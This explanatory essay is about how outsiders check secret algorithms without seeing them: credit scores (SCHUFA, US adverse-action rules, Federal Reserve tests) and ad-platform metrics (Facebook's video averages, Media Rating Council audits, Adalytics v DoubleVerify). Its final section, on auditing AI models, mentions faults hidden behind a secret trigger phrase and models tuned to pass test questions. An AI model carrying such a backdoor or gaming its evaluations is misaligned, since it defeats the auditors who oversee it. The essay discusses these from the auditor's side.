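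This procedure opened on October 29, 2025, after the European Commission adopted detailed rules. Approval can take months, so 2026 was the first year it could produce much research. There is more evidence about a separate duty in Article 40 to give researchers access to public data, such as posts anyone can see. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached this duty by making access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing access to public data. X has challenged the fine in court. Trade secrecy is an especially weak explanation for withholding posts that are already public.

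### Secret or defect?

A firm that only wants to protect a secret should accept a confidential inspection with a published verdict. The Forensic Statistical Tool case instead fits the pattern of an organisation resisting an unfavourable verdict. New York City's medical examiner opposed defence requests for the tool's code, which contained an undisclosed step that could count against defendants. The examiner's office, as a public laboratory, also had less to lose to competitors than a company would. However, its resistance does not show what its staff knew, and they may not have regarded the step as a defect.

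Cybergenetics's motives are harder to infer. It allows tests of the running program and publishes the results of validation studies, but in *Pickett* it offered terms that would have made reading the code almost useless. The expert who read the code in *Ellis* did not name a defect in *Anderson*, although an observer might have taken the *Pickett* terms as a sign of one. The individual terms are more informative than the company's overall resistance. Fear of leaks explains why Cybergenetics would bar phones and competitors' staff, but not why it would prevent an expert from running the code on an isolated computer that it provided.

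SAS kept its algorithms secret even from Houston's school district, a paying customer that did not sell software. A confidentiality agreement would have removed much of the risk of sharing them. But the district kept using the scores without checking them, so SAS had little reason to share the algorithms even in confidence, whether or not its software had faults. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court could have asked Northpointe to show its formula to an independent expert in confidence, but did not. Northpointe's response would have been better evidence of whether its software had faults than its refusal to make the formula public.

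## How has credit scoring been checked while its formulas stayed secret?

Lenders relied on secret formulas long before courts used COMPAS. A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. Regulators have mostly checked scores without making scorers publish their formulas. Applicants can find out the main reasons they were rejected, and banks and researchers can compare scores with whether borrowers later repaid.

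### What the scorer keeps secret

A credit bureau collects records of people's loans, credit cards, missed payments and applications for credit. A formula then turns each person's record into a number. Many formulas have the following form, in which p is the chance that the person repays:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x describes something in the record, such as the number of missed payments, and its weight w sets how much it counts. If the weight of a missed payment is −1.1, each one cuts the odds of repayment to a third of what they were. For a borrower with odds of 30 to 1, one missed payment would lower them to 10 to 1, which raises the chance of default from about 3 to 9 percent.

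The public usually knows which kinds of information count toward a credit score. FICO, the company behind the best-known American score, says payment history makes up 35 percent of its score and the amounts a person owes 30 percent. Nobody can work out from these figures how much one late payment would lower a score, because the formula's exact weights are secret.

Scorers may also keep the definitions of their variables secret, and these can matter as much as the weights. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, now publishes one such definition. It counts a person's inquiries about, and openings of, current accounts and credit cards in the past year, and gives 117 points for none, 82 for one, 44 for two and no points for three or more. Several within 28 days count as one. Someone who makes inquiries at five banks therefore gets 82 points if they all fall within 28 days, but no points if they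 are spread evenly over five months.

The comparison group is a third secret. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a regional court's judgment, explains that SCHUFA's older percentage score is the rate at which a group of people meets its obligations. A reliable payer can get a poor score by resembling less reliable people, and cannot contest the comparison without knowing who is in the group.

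Credit scorers say they keep their formulas secret because a rival with similar records could copy a good formula and people could game it. When SCHUFA explained more about its score in 2022, it still withheld the formula, officially to prevent manipulation, according to Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022).

An applicant who pays bills on time to raise a score also becomes a better risk, so gaming is a problem only when people can raise the score without becoming more likely to repay. In the 2000s, for example, American companies charged customers to be added to strangers' old credit cards, which made the customers' credit histories look longer. This worked even though FICO's formula was secret, because customers only had to know that old accounts raise a score. Neither competition nor gaming is a reason to keep a regulator from seeing the formula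 in confidence.

### From trade secret to explanation

In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a woman who had trouble financing a car after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied wrong information about her. The court held that SCHUFA had to tell her which of her data went into her credit score, but could withhold the weights and comparison groups as trade secrets.

To study SCHUFA's scoring from outside, the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people in 2018 to request their SCHUFA records and donate copies to the groups' OpenSCHUFA project. Journalists from *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed records from more than 2,000 people. They found that some people had poor scores despite having no recorded missed payments, and that different versions of the score could rate the same person quite differently.

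The donors were volunteers, so the project could not estimate how common these cases were. It also had no data on whether the donors later repaid their debts, so it could not measure the scores' accuracy. A poor score for someone with no missed payments could be an accurate prediction, even though it may look unfair. The project could show that the scores were inconsistent, but it could not reconstruct the formula.

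The next challenge relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people who face a fully automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA could answer that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision, while the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the number. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other business relies heavily on the score when deciding on a contract.

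The same court then had to decide what a scorer must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good, although its assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. It claimed trade secrecy and gave her no further information, even after an Austrian court found its explanation inadequate.

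An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the explanation. CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) took a different approach:

- The scorer must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula alone does not meet this duty. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result.
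- If the scorer believes that the required information contains a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see.
- A country may not settle the matter in advance with a rule that trade secrets normally defeat the right of access, as Austrian law did.

So the scoring firm no longer decides alone whether its claim to secrecy is valid. But the ruling does not require the authority to test how well the formula predicts defaults, or to publish its conclusions. It also applies only to automated decisions, so there can still be disputes over whether a score determined the outcome.

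German courts have disagreed about how much SCHUFA must tell consumers about their scores. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind one person's score of 85.96 percent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. A higher regional court in Dresden also favoured consumers. On October 21, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments and sent four cases back for new hearings, as n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

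Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that people can demand details of the calculation only if the score had a real effect on a contract. The court made that easier to prove, because judges will presume that the score was the cause if a business refuses a contract shortly after receiving the score from SCHUFA. Hubrig still objects that people can look into the formula only after it has harmed them. The objection is a reasonable one for someone about to look for a flat, who would want to find any mistake before a landlord sees the score.

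### What has changed at SCHUFA

SCHUFA used to calculate more than 50 scores, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*. BIIA, a trade association for the information industry, reports that SCHUFA showed consumers a different score from the one it sent to businesses. A person could therefore study a score that no lender had used.

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a single score, from 100 to 999 points, that both consumers and businesses see. The score is the sum of points for twelve criteria, which SCHUFA publishes so that people can calculate their own scores. The age of a person's oldest credit card, for example, adds between 0 and 81 points. The court rulings may have hastened the change, but SCHUFA had begun a transparency campaign in 2022, before either EU judgment.

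SCHUFA reported in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25 percent of the companies that used its older scores had switched to the new one, and it expected about half to have switched by the end of 2026. The transition runs until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch.

Some people still object to their scores even when they know how the points are awarded. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, collects complaints from March to May 2026. One man had a score of 695 despite having more than €300,000 in liquid savings and no debts. Others objected to losing points for changing banks or moving house. The federation chose striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are, but they do show that a person can know the scoring rule without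 being able to tell whether it is a good one.

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) added a section on scoring, Section 37a, to Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. The section took effect on November 20, 2026. On request, scorers must disclose the data and criteria they used, the relative weights of the most influential ones, and how much a business can infer from the score. They must also be able to prove with a recognised statistical method that the data are relevant. Scorers may not use a person's age, sex, name, address data or bank transactions.

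Publishing a score's criteria lets outsiders question whether it complies with the ban on address data. One complaint in vzbv's report concerns the age of a person's home address, which SCHUFA included in the new score at launch. Under the old system, only SCHUFA and those it gave access to the formula would have known to ask whether that is address data.

The law's reach is less clear. Its duty to disclose weights does not mention a refused contract, so it might help people who only want to check their score. But the German data protection authorities take the view in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that the section applies directly only to automated decision-making. For other scoring, they say businesses should take its limits on data into account when justifying their use of personal information.

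### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law has long required lenders to explain why they reject an applicant, without requiring anyone to reveal a scoring formula. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You failed to reach our minimum score" does not count as a reason under Regulation B, which implements the act.

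The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can find the reasons for a rejection. Suppose successful applicants average 90 points for having few recent credit applications, 60 for the age of their accounts and 150 for payment history. A rejected applicant has 40, 50 and 145. The shortfalls are 50, 10 and 5, so the first reason is too many recent applications. The company that sells the score can send the lender this reason as a code without disclosing the points.

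The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice when a lender turns someone down because of a credit report or score. The lender must name the bureau and disclose the score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it (plus the number of inquiries, if that was also a key factor). The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

These notices are most useful for finding errors in the data. An applicant who reads "recent missed payment" and has never missed one knows which error to look for. But the applicant cannot check whether the stated reason is the true one, and a lender using a complicated model may not know either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces both acts for many lenders, addressed this in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons.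 In 2023 it added that they may not simply pick the closest item on a standard checklist. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is too vague.

A CFPB circular only explains how the bureau interprets the law. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is still in force.

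### Banks that buy a secret formula

A bank that buys a credit score is in a similar position to Houston's school district, which paid for teacher ratings it could not inspect. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told banks to validate the models they bought as well as the ones they built. If a vendor would not reveal its code, the bank should ask for the vendor's test results, vary the inputs to see how the output changed, and compare the predictions with what happened to its own customers.

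The last of these requires only the scores from the vendor. A bank with 5,000 loans to people whose scores imply a 4 percent chance of default should see about 200 defaults. If it sees 300, it has good reason to complain, and it can change its lending rules without learning what was wrong with the formula.

In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it does not require them to validate models every year, and in April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version. Banks still have a financial reason to run the test, since they lose money when a score is too high. They have less reason to look for scores that are too low, because turning away a good customer doesn't show up as a loss.

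### The Federal Reserve's test

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of how credit scoring affected different groups. The Federal Reserve Board published the results in 2007 as *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*. The report is a good example of how much outsiders can learn about a formula they have not seen.

The Federal Reserve obtained the credit records of 301,536 people, without their names, from the credit bureau TransUnion. The records came from June 2003 and December 2004 and included two commercial credit scores. The Social Security Administration supplied data on race, ethnicity, sex and age, which credit bureaus do not hold in full. The researchers could then see whether people with low scores in 2003 had fallen seriously behind on their debts 18 months later, and whether this differed between demographic groups.

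Both scores predicted which people were more likely to fall behind, in the population as a whole and within every major group. But average scores differed greatly between racial and ethnic groups. On a scale where 50 is the middle of the population, Asian people averaged about 55 on one of the scores, non-Hispanic white people 54, Hispanic people 38 and black people 26.

A gap between groups' average scores does not show that the scores are wrong, so the study compared repayment among people with the same score. Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than their scores predicted, so the scores did not understate their creditworthiness on average. Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did better than predicted. The study suggested that immigrants' short credit histories made them look like young people, who are more likely to fall behind.

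The Federal Reserve also tested whether anything in credit records stood in for race. It could not inspect the commercial formulas, so it built its own model from 312 characteristics in TransUnion's data and re-estimated it in ways that removed the influence of race. The scores barely changed. It found no sign that any characteristic stood in for race, ethnicity or sex, though some partly stood in for age.

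This last finding is weaker evidence about the commercial scores than the comparison with defaults, because it comes from a different formula. The data are also more than twenty years old. Even an accurate prediction can reflect past unfairness. If people in one group pay higher interest or have less family wealth to fall back on, more of them will miss payments, and a score that predicts this correctly will keep their borrowing expensive.

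### A small example

Suppose a tester has 10,000 old scores and knows which borrowers later defaulted. The borrowers belong to two groups, A and B. The scorer has stated a default rate for each band of scores but revealed nothing about its formula.

| Score band | Borrowers (A / B) | Predicted defaults | Observed, everyone | Observed, A | Observed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 / 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
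| Middle | 2,000 / 1,000 | 8% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Low | 1,000 / 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 23% | 17% |

With the groups combined, the predicted defaults match the actual defaults exactly, so the tester can find the fault only by separating the groups. In the lower two bands, the formula predicted 280 defaults in group B, but there were 230. If the predictions were right for group B, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand tests. The formula overestimates group B's risk, and a lender that charges by score band is charging group B's members too much.

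Rivals could not use the table to copy the scorer's formula. But the tester needs data on group membership, which a lender may not have or may not be allowed to collect. American lenders also face less legal pressure to run this test than they once did, because an executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people in group A's low band are there by mistake, because the bureau put a stranger's unpaid debts in their files. These 50 are very reliable, and only one of them defaults. The other 229 defaults come from the remaining 950 people. The table still shows 23 percent and does not reveal the mistakes. If similar mistakes were common when the scorer built its formula, the predictions already reflect them, so even a perfect match between predicted and actual default rates would not rule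 them out.

Only someone who looks at individual files can find this fault, and the person described in the file is best placed to do so. Applicants who are refused therefore need to be given reasons, in addition to any statistical tests. Asked in parliament about the extent of faulty entries at credit bureaus, the German government replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it had no information and pointed to the state data protection authorities.

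The table also leaves out everyone lenders turned away, because they had no loan to default on. The Federal Reserve reduced this problem by using records from many lenders, since someone refused by one bank has often borrowed from another.

### What the scorers accepted

A firm that is only guarding a secret should be willing to help with a study whose results are public. TransUnion did so in the United States by supplying records and scores, which seems to support the American scorers' claims of secrecy. The evidence would be stronger if TransUnion had volunteered, but Congress had ordered the study.

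SCHUFA refused for years to tell individuals the weights in its scores, as either kind of firm might. It later decided to publish the points for a new score, which suggests that the secret was worth less than SCHUFA had claimed, or that it was less worried about people gaming the score. Being open about the new score was also less risky while many customers still paid for the old ones.

Dun & Bradstreet looks worse, because a firm worried only about rivals could have offered to show its calculation to the Austrian authority in confidence. Such a firm also had no commercial reason to leave CK with a good score that contradicted the refusal she had received. Nobody in the case tested whether Dun & Bradstreet's scores predicted defaults, so the fault may have been in the explanation and not in the formula.

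The man with €300,000 and a score of 695 can add up his twelve numbers, but to judge whether 695 is fair, he would also need to know how often people with that score fail to pay and whether people like him fail less often than the rest.

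## How do advertisers verify platforms that will not open their data?

An advertiser that buys space on Facebook or YouTube has no record of its own of how many people saw its ad, because the seller shows the ad, counts the viewers and sends the bill. A bank, by contrast, can compare credit scores with its own record of who repaid. Since 2016 large advertisers have used their spending to get some of these platforms to admit outside accountants. The advertisers have had more success checking how many ads a platform showed than what else was on the screen.

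### What an advertiser pays for

The basic unit of online advertising is the impression, one showing of an ad. An ad can load at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolls down to, so many buyers prefer to count viewable impressions. According to PPC Land, the usual American standard counts an impression as viewable if at least half of the ad's pixels are on screen for one continuous second, or two for a video. Buyers also want the viewer to be a person, but bots, programs that load web pages automatically, can trigger impressions too. The industry calls their visits invalid traffic.

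Suppose an advertiser pays $10,000 for a million impressions, or $10 per thousand. If 600,000 of them are viewable and bots account for a tenth of those, the advertiser has reached people 540,000 times at about $18.50 per thousand, but the bill is the same as if all million had reached people.

An advertiser can see who clicks and what they buy, but most people who see an ad neither click nor buy. On an ordinary website, the advertiser can hire a measurement firm whose code loads with the ad and reports back. Inside the Facebook app, Facebook decides which outside code may run, so its own logs are often the only full record.

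### Facebook's average

In September 2016 Facebook admitted that for more than two years it had overstated how long people watched videos. Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line From Merely Dubious* (2016) explains that Facebook distinguished a "play", which could be a video that started automatically as someone scrolled past, from a "view", which lasted at least three seconds. Facebook calculated the average by dividing the total time people spent watching by the number of views (Fortune, 2016), so plays shorter than three seconds added to the total time but not to the number of views.

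Suppose 1,000 people play a video, and 600 scroll past after one second while 400 watch for ten seconds. The total is 4,600 seconds, so the true average is 4,600 / 1,000, or 4.6 seconds. Facebook's method gives 4,600 / 400, or 11.5 seconds, which is longer than anyone watched.

Both calculations use the same total time, so the size of the error depends only on how many plays became views:

overstatement = plays / views − 1

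In the example, the overstatement is 150 percent. Facebook told the ad-buying agency Publicis that the real figure was probably between 60 and 80 percent, according to Fortune (2016). By this formula, between 56 and 63 percent of plays would have lasted at least three seconds. Advertisers who sued Facebook alleged an overstatement of 150 to 900 percent, which would mean that only 10 to 40 percent of plays lasted that long. An accountant with access to the logs could have settled the question by counting plays and views, and rivals would have learned little from the result about how Facebook works.

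Facebook said the error had not affected what it billed advertisers. The advertisers argued that the error had raised prices by making video ads look more valuable, as MediaPost's *Facebook To Pay $40 Million To Settle Lawsuit Over Inflated Video Metrics* reports. After reading about 80,000 pages of internal records, they alleged that Facebook had known about the problem since January 2015, according to Fortune (2018).

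In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $40 million to settle a lawsuit it called "without merit" (Fortune, 2019). The settlement covered advertisers who bought video ads between February 2015 and September 2016. It did not establish how large the error was or when Facebook learned of it.

### Procter & Gamble's ultimatum

Fortune's *Facebook Pledges More Transparency About Video Ads* (2016) reports that Facebook first responded by announcing a blog for corrections to its data. The corrections would still come from Facebook, and large advertisers wanted someone else to check the numbers. In January 2017 Marc Pritchard, the chief brand officer of Procter & Gamble, then the world's largest advertiser, told an industry conference that platforms had until the end of the year to adopt a common viewability standard and accept outside verification. In February Facebook and Google agreed to audits by the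 Media Rating Council, an American non-profit that sets standards for measuring audiences.

Procter & Gamble also had a check that no platform could block. It cut more than $100 million from its digital advertising in the spring of 2017 and reported no harm to its sales growth. This suggests that some of the ads had been worth little, but it doesn't show why. They may have been shown to bots, or to people who took no interest.

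Facebook received its first accreditation from the Media Rating Council in 2018. According to AdExchanger, that accreditation left some harder questions for a later phase, including the detection of sophisticated bots and how Facebook's viewable video counts compared with the council's standard. A letter from the council to Meta, Facebook's parent company, shows that the accreditation covered both by February 2025 (Media Rating Council, 2025).

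### How a Media Rating Council audit works

The council dates from the 1960s, when Congress held hearings on inaccurate broadcast ratings and concluded that industry audits would be better than government regulation. Media Rating Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process* and its other policies describe roughly the following steps:

1. A company volunteers. It agrees to supply complete information, meet the council's standards and pay for the audit, which PPC Land says can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.
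2. The company goes through a preliminary audit. In some cases it can keep the findings from the council's members, though not from the council's staff, under a policy of the Media Rating Council (2023).
3. An independent accounting firm tests how the company collects data, removes invalid traffic, calculates its results and describes its methods to customers.
4. The accountants' report, which contains proprietary details, goes to the council's members in confidence. Members include advertisers, agencies and media companies.
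5. A committee of members votes, followed by the full board, which has about 170 votes according to Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?*. Firms that only supply measurements cannot be members.
6. The council publishes its decision and, if it grants accreditation, a letter listing exactly what the accreditation covers. The company must also tell its customers about its methods and known errors.
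7. The company repeats the audit every year or loses its accreditation.

These companies therefore accept confidential inspection and a published verdict but keep most of the evidence private. They also let many people read the confidential report. If 170 people read it and each had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 16 percent. Companies that agree to this presumably trust the members or think the report contains little a rival could use.

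The council sometimes rules against the companies it audits. In 2021 it suspended its accreditation of Nielsen, which produces America's main television ratings, after finding that Nielsen had undercounted viewing among adults aged 18 to 49 by 2 to 6 percent. But the council cannot stop anyone from selling unaccredited numbers. When it refused to accredit Nielsen's new local meters in 2004, Nielsen introduced them in three cities anyway.

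### Which platforms have accreditation?

Accreditation covers a particular measurement in a particular place, such as viewable video ads in a mobile app. It may also cover brand safety, which means keeping ads away from content that could embarrass the advertiser, such as violent videos. The table draws on a chart that the Media Rating Council (2026) published in July and on its quarterly decisions.

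| Platform | Accreditation it holds | What it lacks or has lost |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Google) | Impressions and viewability for its main video formats, and brand safety | Brand safety for live streams |
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | Impressions, viewability and bot filtering for many types of ad | Brand safety, lost in September 2025 |
| Amazon | Clicks on sponsored products, and impressions and viewability in much of its ad-buying service | Brand safety |
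| LinkedIn | Impressions and clicks | Viewability and brand safety |
| Pinterest | Impressions and clicks for display ads | Brand safety |
| Snap | Impressions, viewability and clicks in its mobile app | The same measurements on its desktop site, denied in September 2025 |
| TikTok | None for its own measurements | Left the process in December 2025 |
| X | None | All measurements |

Three of these gaps arose because platforms withdrew. The Media Rating Council (2025) denied Snap accreditation for its desktop site because Snap had pulled out of that part of the process. The Media Rating Council (2026) removed TikTok from its list of companies seeking accreditation, citing TikTok's "lack of intent to engage in third-party audit".

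Meta earned brand-safety accreditation from the Media Rating Council for its Facebook and Instagram feeds in June 2025, but told the council in September that it would not continue the yearly audits. In MediaPost's *Meta Loses MRC Accreditation For Instagram, Facebook Feeds*, Arielle Garcia of the watchdog group Check My Ads suggested that Meta saw the audits as an unnecessary expense and perhaps a liability. Earlier that year, Meta had relaxed its approach to content when it replaced its fact-checking programme with notes written by users. A Meta spokesperson said that advertisers valued checks by outside measurement firms, according to EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*.

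### Following money through the auctions

Advertisers have used a different method on ordinary websites, where publishers sell much of their ad space through automated auctions. The advertiser's money passes through several companies before it reaches the publisher, and each company keeps its own records. ISBA, which represents British advertisers, asked the accounting firm PwC to match these records for 15 advertisers and 12 publishers.

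PwC spent many months obtaining data for the *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020), because it needed permission from companies along the whole supply chain and they sent their records in different formats. The study covered 267 million impressions, but PwC could follow only 31 million of them, or 12 percent, from advertiser to publisher. Publishers received 51 percent of what advertisers spent on those 31 million impressions. PwC could explain most of the rest as fees, but it could not account for 15 percent of the spending.

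PwC suggested that the missing 15 percent could reflect gaps in the data, fees it could not see or companies reselling ad space to one another, so the money was not necessarily stolen. The figure also excludes the other 236 million impressions, whose records may have been worse.

In ISBA's follow-up study, published in January 2023, PwC matched a much larger share of impressions. Publishers received 65 percent of the money, and the unexplained share fell to 3 percent. Better records probably explain some of this improvement, but the companies also knew that PwC would return and had a reason to clean up their fees.

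The American equivalent of ISBA, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), had similar trouble getting data. Of the 67 advertisers that wanted to join its 2023 study, only 21 took part, largely because of legal obstacles to sharing data. The study examined $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions. Of every dollar that entered an ad-buying platform, 29 cents went to fees and 35 cents to ads that nobody could see, that bots loaded or that ran on poor websites built mainly to carry advertising. The remaining 36 cents bought ads that could reach a person on a better site. In the ANA's December 2024 benchmark, that figure had risen to 43.9 cents.

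The ANA's 35 cents is waste that the ANA could identify, whereas ISBA's 15 percent is money that PwC could not trace, so the two figures are not comparable. Both studies were possible because several companies held separate records of the same sale, which PwC and others could compare. When an advertiser buys space in Facebook's feed directly from Facebook, Facebook holds nearly all the records, so there is little to compare them with.

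### Measuring with the platform's own data

Advertisers often hire firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science to check a platform's counts. In its spring 2026 decisions, the Media Rating Council (2026) distinguishes between data that DoubleVerify collects with its own code, which loads with the ad, and data that it processes about ads on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The YouTube data comes through a Google system called Ads Data Hub.

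Ron Pinelli, a senior executive at the council, says the council does not consider this use of Google's data "direct independent measurement" (Pinelli describes the arrangement in *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*). A measurement firm working this way could have caught Facebook's 2016 mistake if Facebook had supplied both plays and views, because the mistake was in the division. If Facebook had supplied only views, or had failed to record some plays, the firm would probably have repeated the error.

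The council reduces this risk by auditing both how Google collects and sends the YouTube data and how the measurement firm processes it. The advertiser then relies mainly on the council's accountants, who have seen Google's system, while the measurement firm has seen only its output.

### Adalytics and DoubleVerify

Advertisers can also check a seller from outside. In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyses online advertising, published a report on ads that websites had served to bots. Many of the bots identified themselves as bots or ran from known data centres, so they should have been easy to filter out. Adalytics found that some of these ads came from brands whose ads contained DoubleVerify's code.

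DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising over a report on bot traffic. DoubleVerify sells a filter that tries to avoid bots before an advertiser bids for space, and says it stops 99 percent of simpler bot traffic. It also checks ads after they appear, removes simple bots from the count that advertisers pay for, and flags malicious ones so that customers can seek refunds. Tushnet (2026) reports in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* that DoubleVerify accuses Adalytics of ignoring this second stage and so implying that customers regularly pay for bots. DoubleVerify says it had caught every impression in the report that it could find in its records, and that at least 62 of the report's 115 screenshots had no apparent connection to its customers.

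Adalytics replies that its report covered only filtering before the bid, as its title indicates, and never claimed that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for particular ads. Adalytics also called the lawsuit an attempt by a large corporation to silence criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. In the report, Adalytics had warned readers not to draw conclusions about fault or scale.

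Screenshots are good evidence that some ads reach bots, which DoubleVerify does not deny, but they reveal little about how well a filter works. If bots create 100 million chances to show an ad, a filter that stops 99 percent of them still lets through a million, enough for a researcher to fill a report with examples. An advertiser most needs to know how many of the ads shown to bots it paid for, and that information is in billing records the public cannot see.

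On April 27, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang let most of the case proceed, dismissing only the claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not show that the report was wrong. The judge was sceptical of some of DoubleVerify's arguments. But Adalytics had written that log files and invoices "suggested that advertisers were billed" for ads served to bots, and he found that readers could take this to include DoubleVerify's customers, despite the report's general warnings.

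The two companies compete, so neither is a neutral judge of the other. Nielsen completed its purchase of DoubleVerify in December 2026, according to afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026). DoubleVerify also faces shareholder lawsuits, including one alleging that it overbilled customers for bot traffic. That case could bring some billing records into court.

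### Why buyers got as far as they did

Advertisers have several advantages over the defendants and teachers who challenged secret algorithms. They buy ads every day, so they can punish a platform by spending less the next month. They also lose money directly when a platform's count is too high.

Advertisers can also act together, which helps because audits are expensive. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and would save advertisers 5 percent of what they spend on a platform. An advertiser that spends $2 million would save $100,000, too little to justify the audit. Ten such advertisers would together save $1 million, enough to cover it. The council in effect lets its members act together in this way, since one audit serves every buyer.

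But joint pressure has legal risks. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large brands, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott over the content on its platform. The federation closed its brand-safety group within days. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026), more than a year and a half after the group closed.

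Advertisers also have less influence over a platform they cannot easily replace. A brand that wants to reach teenagers may keep buying ads on TikTok even if accountants have not checked its numbers. Even on accredited platforms, audits of impressions do not establish whether the auction set the right price. The council issued a standard for disclosing auction rules in January 2026, but PPC Land notes that the draft was non-binding and would not force closed platforms to comply.

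Finally, advertisers mostly asked for checks on what they were buying. They wanted to know whether a person had seen the ad, and had less reason to ask how the platform affected that person. Outside researchers have had to study those effects without advertisers' bargaining power.

### What the withdrawals suggest

Meta lets the council's accountants inspect its counts of impressions and views but withdrew from the audit of its brand-safety controls. Both audits had the same confidentiality rules, and Meta had already been through the brand-safety inspection once, so fear of leaks is a poor explanation for the withdrawal. Meta may have expected a worse verdict after changing its approach to content, or decided that too few advertisers cared about the accreditation to justify the cost.

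TikTok would find it hard to argue that its counting methods are too secret for an audit when Google, Meta and Amazon all allow one. It does not refuse all outside measurement, since in April 2026 the council accredited DoubleVerify's measurement of video ads in TikTok's mobile app. But the council's accountants have not audited TikTok's own systems. TikTok may see no need for an audit because advertisers keep buying without one, so its refusal is weak evidence that its numbers are wrong.

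DoubleVerify has accepted yearly audits of its methods, including parts of the filter that Adalytics criticised. It could also let an accountant trace the impressions in the Adalytics report to its customers' invoices and publish how many of them the customers paid for. Its lawyers might object while the case continues, but that number would not help a rival or a bot's operator get past its filter.

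## How much access does an audit of an AI model need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An accountant can count ad impressions from a platform's logs without learning how the platform chooses its ads. Similarly, an AI auditor can settle some claims by asking the model enough questions, but others require access to its internal signals or to records outside the model.

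### What testing from outside misses

In 2024 Casper and colleagues explained why an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can miss serious faults. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a fault appears on one prompt in a million, an auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. A 95 percent chance would take about three million prompts. A fault that someone had hidden behind a secret phrase could appear far less often than one prompt in a million.

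Outputs can also be misleading, for instance when a developer has tuned the model to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault. An outside tester can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its bad answers, which matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter.

An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether harmful knowledge has survived safety training. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An outside tester can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. If the model's internal signals did not distinguish conservative from liberal users, that would be stronger evidence that it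 treats them alike.

While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. This argument is weaker against showing an auditor the weights, because they govern a trained model's behaviour more than its code does. But companies still rarely grant deeper access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described access to internals, training data and internal test results as "highly limited".

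### A model with a hidden objective

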